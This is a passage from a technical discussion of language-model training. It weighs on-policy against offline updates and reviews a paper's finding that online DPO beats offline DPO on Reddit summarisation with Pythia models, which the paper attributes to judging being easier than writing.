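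Another possible explanation is that the training text is on-policy. Text from the model itself contains mostly tokens to which it already assigns high probability. These tokens have smaller score vectors, so each update is smaller. In the three-answer example, the absolute values of the score vector's entries add up to 0.92 on average when the model draws the answer and to 1.8 when a dataset always supplies C. This would hold with or without a reward, although optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates and could hide the effect.

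A fair test would train one model by RL and another by cross-entropy on its own fresh rollouts, with the same learning rate, number of steps and numerical format. It would measure the weight changes before rounding. Training a third model on a fixed dataset under the same conditions would show whether the source of the text matters. Even with a clear result, we might learn little about behaviour, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that sparsity did not reliably predict forgetting.

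### Online and offline training on preferences

Preference training allows a cleaner comparison, because developers can use the same loss for recorded and newly sampled responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes this comparison with DPO. In the offline version, the language model trains on recorded pairs of responses ranked by people. In the online version, a reward model first learns from the same pairs. The language model then generates 25 responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair for the DPO loss.

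The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summary was better than a human one. All the runs started from the same SFT model and used the same human preferences and training settings. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
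| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The advantage of online training is surprising, because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond the recorded ones, and sampling from the policy adds none. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, the two methods produce the same policy when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

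The difference between black-box reward and differentiable loss cannot explain the result, because both versions backpropagate through the same DPO loss and both use feedback that only ranks two responses. Further experiments count against five hypotheses that the paper lists. One is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. The others concern drift from the original model, ease of optimisation, the amount of data available to the reward model and the reward model's performance on unfamiliar text.

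The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge well from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write well directly. Online training searches only the policies that suit a simple judge, whereas offline training searches all policies. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as large reward models did.

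Two further experiments removed the difference in difficulty, and online training's advantage nearly disappeared in both. In the first, the summaries had only two words, and the online version won 23.2% of comparisons while the offline version won 21.9%. The second scored each summary by its overlap with a hidden human-written one, so an accurate judge would have to know the hidden text and could write it out. Online training scored 0.352 and offline training 0.354. The policy still wrote its own responses in the two-word experiment, so on-policy sampling alone was not enough to produce the larger gain.

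This does not contradict the results on forgetting, because the experiments measure different things. Staying close to the original model may protect old skills, while a simple judge may help the model learn a new one. An experiment could separate the effect of the judge from that of the sampling by using the same reward model to rank a fixed set of responses from another model, with the policy, the loss and the number of pairs unchanged. If that closed most of the gap with online training, the benefit would come from the learned judge. If the gap remained, the policy's own samples would matter more than the paper's explanation implies.
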